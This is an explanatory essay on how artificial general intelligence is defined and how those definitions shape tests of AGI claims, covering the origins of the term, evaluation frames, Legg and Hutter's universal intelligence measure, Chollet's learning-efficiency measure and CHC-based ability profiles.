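# How AGI is defined, and how the definition shapes the testing of AGI claims

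## What AGI means and what any test of it must fix

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability at roughly human level or above. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as a chess program that can beat every human at chess but do nothing else. An AGI could play chess, work on tax law and plan a bridge, and could learn kinds of work it had never met before. Several companies say they aim to build one. Researchers mostly agree on this broad definition but disagree about whether particular systems meet it.

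Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when people can announce it, and that the announcement can change company valuations, trigger regulation and alter firms' contractual obligations to each other. Yet according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no test of AGI is generally accepted, and the two technology executives who said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived named neither a definition nor a test.

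### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper about arms races called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He feared that fully automated arms production would push rival states to strike first. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human thought. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it read as more abstract than Gubrud's original.

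The people who spread the term did not know of Gubrud's paper. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As he recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel dates the suggestion to about 2002 and the book to 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.) Goertzel liked the echo of psychology's "g factor", a single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. But he had doubts about the word "general", since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general" and any real system will be better at some kinds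 of problem than at others.

The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that a system had no information about when it was built. Gubrud's was mainly about replacing people at work. Both ideas are still in use.

### What the definitions count

Aguilera Briones sorts published definitions of AGI by the achievement each requires. Two definitions that both contain the phrase "human-level" can belong to different families if one concerns finished tasks and the other the speed of learning. ARC Prize, which builds tests from unfamiliar puzzles and games, defines AGI in terms of learning in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, starts from the test batteries that psychologists give to people and converts the results into a score from 0% to 100%. In 2023, Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a scale of performance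 levels. Another family defines AGI in economic terms.

| What the definition counts | What a system must do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of learning | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | ARC Prize |
| A profile of mental abilities | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | *A Definition of AGI* |
| Performance at tasks | Outperform half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Levels of AGI ("competent" level) |
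| Economic work | Take over work that people now do | The economic family in Aguilera Briones |

The same machine can satisfy one row and fail another. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years ago with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. The two could agree on everything these systems do and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

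Aguilera Briones tested one claim against each family of definitions to see how far they diverge. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and the evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources. The claim held only under definitions that simply count performance at tasks. It did not hold under definitions based on a scale of capabilities, a mental profile or learning. Levels of AGI, which uses a scale, put the leading models on its first level, "emerging", and no public system had reached "competent". The economic definitions could not be applied without data on machines replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so the exercise illustrates the split but is a poor measure of its size.

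### From an idea to a score

Researchers cannot measure intelligence directly, the way one measures height with a ruler, so they use benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference answer.

Every benchmark relies on an operationalisation, the replacement of a concept by a procedure that someone can carry out and score. In GSM8K, according to *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the concept is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the procedure is to count how many answers match the correct ones. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* uses the AIME, a mathematics competition, to show how it can fail. Contestants sit the AIME without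 calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score is a bad guide to how well it handles large numbers.

Such failures matter more because benchmark builders do not routinely check for them. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users want a model that can do mathematics, not just one that does well on a particular mathematics benchmark, because they may let it file their taxes or price their insurance. "General intelligence" is a much wider concept than mathematics, so testing it requires a larger step from concept to procedure.

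The harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can see, remember and use. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software engineering tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that a score without its harness is incomplete. The human baseline is the human performance with which a system's score is compared. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. The baseline therefore leaves out players who did not finish the level.

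### The five parts of an evaluation frame

Before testing the claim that a system "matches humans at most cognitive tasks", evaluators must choose the tasks, the weight of each task, the human comparison group, the test conditions and resources, and the pass mark. These five choices make up an evaluation frame.

A little notation shows where each choice enters. Number the chosen tasks from 1 to n. For each task i, let mᵢ be 1 if the system, under the chosen conditions, does at least as well as the chosen humans, and 0 if it does not. Let wᵢ be the weight of the task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The system's score is then

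S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

and the claim is true if S reaches the pass mark. The sentence supplies none of these quantities, apart from a hint in "most" that the pass mark lies above one half.

Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, among them social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), and find large gaps in the existing tests for both. A tester who takes tasks only from existing tests will leave these faculties out, and a system that is weak in them will look better than it should. Convenience also affects which items are used to test a single ability. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 27% drew at least some of their items from whatever was readily available.

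Changing how tasks are weighted can reverse a verdict without new testing. Suppose a system matches people on 80 of 100 tasks. With equal weights, S is 0.8, which is clearly "most". But if the 20 tasks it fails take up 60% of the time people spend on all 100, S is 0.4 when weighted by time, and the sentence is false on the same results.

"Humans" could mean many different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while Levels of AGI refers to skilled adults. A system that drafts contracts better than the typical school-leaver may still draft them worse than every practising lawyer.

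Conditions cover time, money, number of attempts, tools and the harness. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a quiz on historical events, the quiz measures only its ability to search, not its memory. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools. Testers also have to decide whether they are judging a model or the product that people will use. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends running a model in several harnesses to judge the model itself, and treating the harness as part of what is measured to judge the product.

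The last thing to fix is the pass mark, which depends on the words "matches" and "most". "Matches" might mean reaching the median person or the 99th percentile, and "most" might mean 51% of the weight or 95%. Some frames do not use a weighted total. For Burnell and colleagues, a system that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties lacks the generality of human intelligence, however well it does in the other nine. Under that rule, the system that succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks fails if its 20 failures include every task that tests, say, learning.

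### Intrinsic, conditional and relational properties

Many real properties can be measured only relative to a frame, so needing one doesn't show that general intelligence is a matter of choice. The implications of needing a frame depend on the kind of property, and there are three kinds to distinguish.

Mass is an intrinsic property. A two-kilogram block has the same mass on Earth and on the Moon, whatever is around it and whether or not anyone weighs it. If two instruments give different masses for the block, at least one is wrong.

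Being nearby is relational. A shop can be near one house and far from another, and it can stop being near you because you moved, without the shop changing. "Is the shop nearby in itself?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't specify a place to measure from.

To say that sugar is soluble means that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A sugar lump is soluble even if it stays in a dry jar and never dissolves. But the amount that dissolves depends on the conditions. A litre of water dissolves about two kilograms of table sugar at room temperature and more than twice that near boiling point, while cooking oil dissolves almost none. Two chemists who report different figures for cold and hot water are both right. They choose the liquid and the temperature, but the physical properties of the sugar and the liquid then determine how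 much dissolves.

If general intelligence is like this, both sides of the argument about AGI are partly right. What a given model would do on given tasks with given tools doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But there may be no single answer to how able the model is when the tasks and tools aren't specified. On this reading, the two scores of Claude Opus 4.5 are like the figures for cold and hot water, and neither is the one true score. Burnell and colleagues come close to this position. They recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, and concede the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

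The comparison with sugar is imperfect in two ways. Chemists have conventional conditions, such as water at 25°C, which let them compare substances without argument, and AI testing has no equivalent. The definition of AGI also includes a comparison with people, and that part is relational. If better schooling improved the median adult's reasoning, a system could drop below the median without any change in what it can do. So someone can think that a model's abilities are conditional in the way solubility is, and still think that the label "AGI" partly reflects how capable people currently are.

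### The question and the four disagreements

On the intrinsic view, general intelligence is a property of the system itself, which tests measure well or badly. On the frame-dependent view, "this is AGI" is true or false only relative to a stated evaluation frame. The conditional reading lies between these views, and how much room they leave for it depends on four disputes on which there is evidence.

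One question is whether AI models have a single general ability at all. If models' scores on very different tests rise and fall together, one ability might explain the scores, much as sugar's molecular structure explains why it dissolves. But Kearns finds that the common dimension statisticians extract from such scores tends to be a stand-in for model size.

People also disagree about whether a score belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its harness. Those who hold the first, intrinsic view treat gaps like the one for Claude Opus 4.5 as measurement error to remove, while those who hold the second expect such gaps.

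Another open question is how much the choice of human baseline, weights and pass mark changes the verdict. My invented hundred-task example shows only that a reversal is possible. If every reasonable frame gave the same verdict on a real system, the frame-dependent view would be correct but would hardly matter.

The last dispute is over what passing a test proves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in one of two harnesses. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that such a result would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

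## The view that intelligence is a quantity a system has

An IQ score compares a person with other people, whose average is set at 100. Machines have no such comparison group, and the average of one would change with every new model. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, therefore looked for an absolute scale that could score a fly, a chess computer or a person. Their measure is an attempt to make the intrinsic view exact. If it works, disputes about whether a system is AGI can be settled by measuring the system well and agreeing on a threshold.

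The argument for such a measure starts with the fact that human intelligence tests work badly for machines. Mental arithmetic once seemed a hallmark of intelligence, but any calculator can do it. A computer could also get a respectable IQ score by using separate special-purpose programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and so on, yet be almost useless at everything else. Testers can add more kinds of question, but then they have to choose which kinds. A formula that covers every possible task would remove that choice.

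### One number for any agent

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent is anything that sends out actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do in animal training, because a test for any agent can't depend on the agent understanding language.

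In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this scheme.

The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

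where

- π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

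A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but nobody designing an intelligence test would call 58 the right answer. Under this weighting, agents that favour simple explanations do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor, and without it the formula's weights need another justification.

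The measure ranks simple cases sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. A trivial program that remembers which action brought reward after each observation scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses this scale, treating AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum that ends at AIXI, and deliberately gives no exact threshold for either.

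Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score on their scale. They suspect that a human might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the scale to define AGI, because the definition needs a human level to compare with.

### The choice of reference machine

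The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To calculate K, someone must first choose a reference machine, the universal computer on which the programs run. ("Universal" means that it can run any program that any other computer can.)

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one machine and 3, 2 and 1 bits on another. Agent A succeeds only in the first environment, and agent B succeeds only in the other two.

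| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 (1 bit) | 0.125 (3 bits) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.5 (1 bit) | 0 | 1 |

A scores higher than B on machine 1 (0.5 to 0.375) but lower on machine 2 (0.125 to 0.75), even though the agents are the same and the calculations are correct.

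Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change in this way. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever, and they give this environment a weight of 0.999. Any agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and any other scores below 0.001, whatever it can do in other environments. With constructions of this kind, they prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also show that AIXI, which no agent can outscore on its own reference machine, can score almost zero on another, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

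The choice of universal machine can change which system ranks higher, despite the invariance theorem that defenders can cite. Under the theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, c, however complex the object is, because any universal machine can run a translator for any other. For a string of a billion bits, a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters. But K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a change of c bits can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c. In the three-environment example, the ranking flips even though no complexity changes by more than 2 bits. The theorem guarantees that A stays ahead of B only if A's score is more than 4^c times B's, because A's score could shrink by a factor of 2^c while B's grows by the same factor. With a translator of 10 bits, A's score would have to be about a million times B's.

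Leike and Hutter add a deeper reason why the theorem doesn't carry over from prediction to action. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions receives the same data whatever it predicts, so it corrects itself after a limited number of errors. An agent receives data only about the results of its own actions. If its initial assumptions imply that leaving a certain path means zero reward forever, it will stay on the path and never get the evidence that would correct them.

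The other reply is to allow only "natural" machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the rigged machines are artificial, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent systems. But nobody has found a good criterion of naturalness. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the calculation never reaches a stable answer. One could allow only machines that need just a short translator to run a reference machine's programs, but then one has to choose the reference machine. This rule would also still admit some rigged machines. Leike and Hutter describe one that needs at most 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, yet on it an agent abandons a prescribed course of action only if it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

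These worst cases show that the mathematics doesn't determine which machines are sensible, but they don't prove that sensible machines disagree much. Still, choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights, and Υ has the same form as S, the weighted score for a list of tasks, with 2^(−K) as the weight of each environment and V as the result in it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that any such sum also assumes that performances in quite different environments belong on one scale. Once someone has fixed the machine, an agent's score is a fact about the agent. This conditional reading, which likens intelligence to solubility, falls short of the absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted.

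The 2025 survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* criticises AI researchers for treating software as a mind with an intelligence of its own, when what software achieves depends on the machine that interprets it. Descartes thought that the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland, and the survey argues that these researchers "have exchanged the pineal gland for a Turing machine". It defines intelligence as adaptability instead.

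### From the formula to a test

Even if everyone agrees on a machine, nobody can calculate Υ. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will eventually stop. So researchers can only find an upper bound on K, and discovering a shorter program would lower it.

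Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. No one can check this completely, so in practice they run a set of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing these tests, someone could build a regular sequence that counted as random. To test intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, letting the agent act in each, and weighting each result by the length of the environment's program.

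*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) turned this suggestion into a practical design, the anytime intelligence test. The test replaces K with Levin's Kt, which a computer can calculate and which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps comes to 10 + 10 = 20 bits, while a 15-bit program that runs for 8 steps comes to 15 + 3 = 18. The test excludes environments that would waste the tester's time, such as those that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and it gives complex environments more weight than Υ does. It adjusts the difficulty to the examinee's level, and the tester can stop at any time and use the current estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

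The anytime test was meant to work for animals, people and machines. In one illustration, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports on a prototype for comparing AI algorithms with people. The results were poor, and *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". It adds that a universal test must keep the task the same and adapt the interface to each examinee. The AGI Society still lists the anytime test among the proposed tests of general intelligence.

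The C-test, a simpler related test, has lasted better. Hernández-Orallo built it in the late 1990s from letter series graded by their Kt complexity. The series a, d, g, j (answer: m) has complexity 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer: g) has complexity 12. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. Other researchers later showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as confirmation that series like these capture only part of intelligence.

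*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the idea with language models as the reference machines. In a typical item, the examinee has to supply the next five terms of the list Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, which runs clockwise around the Mediterranean. An item's difficulty is the smallest number of bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the list, plus the logarithm of the amount of text the model processes in doing so. A hint takes few bits if the model can predict its wording from the list.

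Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, and 51 of 151 items passed all the checks. He then gave those items to twelve models. The correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' success was −0.79, so difficulty measured with a weak model predicted fairly well which items much stronger models would fail. This supports the idea that difficulty can be measured without testing people.

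In the same study, changing the reference machine can also change which of two models ranks higher. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, Claude Haiku 4.5 is expected to solve at least two thirds of items up to a difficulty of 69 bits, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite up to 59. With Phi-4, another small model, the limit is 59 bits for Haiku and 71 for Flash-Lite. Larger differences remain, with the six strongest models ahead of the other six on all three reference machines. The change in ranking may come partly from the items, since a different set was certified with each reference machine. All three machines were also trained on human text, so they resemble each other far more than the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs do. Hernández-Orallo accepts that the test is biased towards English and Western culture, and notes that others could use different models to build versions for other cultures.

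The practical versions get stable results partly by giving up neutrality. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) gives it up entirely. It calls Υ "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a finite list of tasks weighted by difficulty, which brings back the choice of tasks that the formula was supposed to remove.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, whose puzzles began the ARC-AGI series, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system can become extremely good at a known task without being intelligent. Its developers can write the solution into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue largely did, or they can supply enough training data.

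With enough data, a program can become skilled at one game without learning anything it could use in another. For example, it could store situations from a video game with a good move for each, then handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. If the game can generate unlimited practice, the stored situations would eventually cover nearly everything that can happen, and the program would play superbly. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

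For Chollet, then, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in a chosen scope. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through.) Chollet defines the terms by the length of programs, as Legg and Hutter do:

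- Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before it starts on the task.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning, relative to the length of that solution. Repeating what the system already knows adds nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. If the test only repeats the training, this is zero.

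Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task of value 1, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.4 units of experience and scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9. The second needs 0.9 units and scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.45. Despite equal skill, the first is twice as intelligent on this task. A system with the solution built in scores close to zero, however well it performs, because its generalisation difficulty is close to zero.

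Chollet calls this a "very different perspective" from Legg and Hutter's, while *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* describes it as a descendant of theirs. The survey has a point about the mathematics, because Chollet's program lengths, like Legg and Hutter's measure, presuppose a fixed universal machine and are uncomputable. Changing the machine could change the ratios, especially where the programs are short.

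### How much Chollet concedes

Chollet rejects an absolute scale of intelligence. He thinks it "conceptually unsound" to aim for general intelligence in an absolute sense, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They cope well with shapes in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. The no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no method beats any other across all possible problems, also support his position. Chollet therefore limits the scope to tasks that matter to humans, because he thinks they are the only ones we can currently assess.

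Chollet concedes a great deal to the frame-dependent view, because his definition takes all five parts of an evaluation frame as inputs. The scope fixes the tasks, and the values fix their weights. The pass mark is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, which Chollet calls a "subjective threshold". Human priors and a human amount of practice supply the comparison group and many of the test conditions. Chollet also doesn't present his definition as the one true definition of intelligence.

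Two points still favor the view that intelligence is a quantity a system has. When the inputs are fixed, how efficiently a system learns is a fact about that system. Chollet also gives a reason to reject some frames, which is that a test that ignores priors and experience may measure the developers' budget. That reason is consistent with the frame-dependent view but doesn't follow from it.

The two measures can also give the same machine opposite scores. Suppose someone built an impossibly large table that listed a good response to every situation in a vast range of environments. Legg and Hutter say they would not care how it worked, and it would score high on their measure because it would solve a huge range of problems. They also deny that saving resources makes a system more intelligent, so a rat that reasoned as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person for having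 a smaller brain. (They do count speed of learning indirectly, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards.) On Chollet's formula, the table would score almost nothing, because all its responses were built in from the start. Further experiments on the table would not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what it can do.

Newer proposals haven't brought agreement. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares definitions that include reward, learning efficiency and prediction, and settles on another, the EPH. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which also uses Kolmogorov complexity, considers the objection that it merely redefines the word. It replies that the objection assumes there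 is a "real" intelligence for the definition to miss, and that no consensus definition exists. This protects the definition but is a poor defence of the intrinsic view, which requires something real that a definition could get wrong.

### The tests each definition calls for

Legg and Hutter's definition calls for a large random sample of computer-generated environments, in which the agent learns by acting and needs no language. Chollet warns against tasks that a program can generate, because developers could use the same program to produce unlimited practice. Under his definition, a good test has tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, with only a few examples of each. The test's designers should list the knowledge it assumes and keep this close to what humans are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space. They should also provide evidence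 that people or systems that do well on the test do well at real tasks.

Part of Chollet's formula is easier to measure than the rest. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measures how much experience of a game a system needed by counting its actions. The count leaves out everything the system learned in training before it saw the game, which belongs under priors in the formula.

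## The view that general intelligence is a set of human mental abilities

Legg and Hutter looked for a scale of intelligence that made no reference to people. Another approach is to list the mental abilities that people have and call a machine an AGI when it has all of them at a human level. Legg has since tried this too, in the framework that he, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026.

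*A Definition of AGI* starts from people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have and how to test each one separately. A developer who adopts their list can't quietly drop the abilities its own model does badly on. Because people already take these tests, "human level" has a definite meaning on each one.

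### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. The strong correlations within each pair suggest separate verbal and spatial abilities, while the weaker correlations between the pairs suggest that something more general contributes to both.

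Many analyses of this kind led psychologists to a theory with three levels. General intelligence is at the top. The second level consists of broad abilities, such as visual processing and reasoning about new problems. Each broad ability divides into narrow ones. Visual processing, for example, includes picturing how a flat pattern folds into a cube and finding a way through a maze. The theory's founders disagreed about the top level, because Carroll thought the general ability was real and Horn did not.

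Since the late 1990s, nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They refer readers to its critics but don't discuss the criticisms.

### A score out of 100

"A Definition of AGI" compares a system with a well-educated adult in versatility (the breadth of its abilities) and proficiency (their depth). It tests ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

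| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve word problems and calculus exercises | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
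| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities worth a few points. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each ability and give examples, but they set no fixed questions and let testers use the best test available. For some abilities, one benchmark is enough. A system that scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, earns both points for arithmetic, provided it hasn't memorised the answers. Usually a benchmark is only a minimum requirement, because a system can do well on a dataset without having the ability it is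 meant to test. Graders must use their judgement on the remaining items, so two graders may score the same system differently.

To test long-term memory storage, a tester might give the system a 3,000-word story and ask about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester asks the questions in a new session, with outside tools switched off. In the original session, the story could still be in the model's context window (the text available to it while it answers), in which case the test would measure working memory instead.

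The human standard varies from item to item. Full marks on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of patterns with a missing piece, require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population, while full marks for producing ideas quickly require only the level of a typical well-educated adult. In science, the top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology earns full marks, so a system could score 100 without knowing any chemistry. Few graduates would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 means mastering everything they test, which is more than having a college degree.

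GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that developers finish training these models before anyone uses them, so the models learn nothing lasting from their users and begin each session afresh.

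A profile is jagged when ability is very high in some areas and very low in others. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation. The scores understate the unevenness, because knowledge far beyond any person's earns no more than the maximum of 10. But "jagged" is a judgment by human standards. On a list of things computers do well, such as storing a million digits exactly, people would have the jagged profile.

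These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra or its competitors would score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) covers some newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but uses 17 other benchmarks instead of the ten domains. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 opinion piece from the consultancy Forrester, observed that when the ARC-AGI-3 run ended, Astra lost what it had learned while playing. This is indirect evidence that Astra would probably still score low on long-term memory storage.

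Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance in October 2025 that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. Khoja and Hiscott predict in the essay that ordinary engineering will close most of the gaps, but that long-term memory will require a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models.

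### A profile of percentiles

Burnell and colleagues also base their ten faculties on human abilities, but they draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

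Evaluators would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in several formats, because a task's layout alone can affect how well people and machines do on it. The tasks should stay private so that no model can train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. Then a large sample of adults would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. For each faculty, the evaluators would work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

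Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people in reasoning, 80% in memory and 30% in social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would consider the 30% a significant weakness that will probably cause trouble in some real situations, regardless of the other scores. A system that scores above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample in each one. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do.

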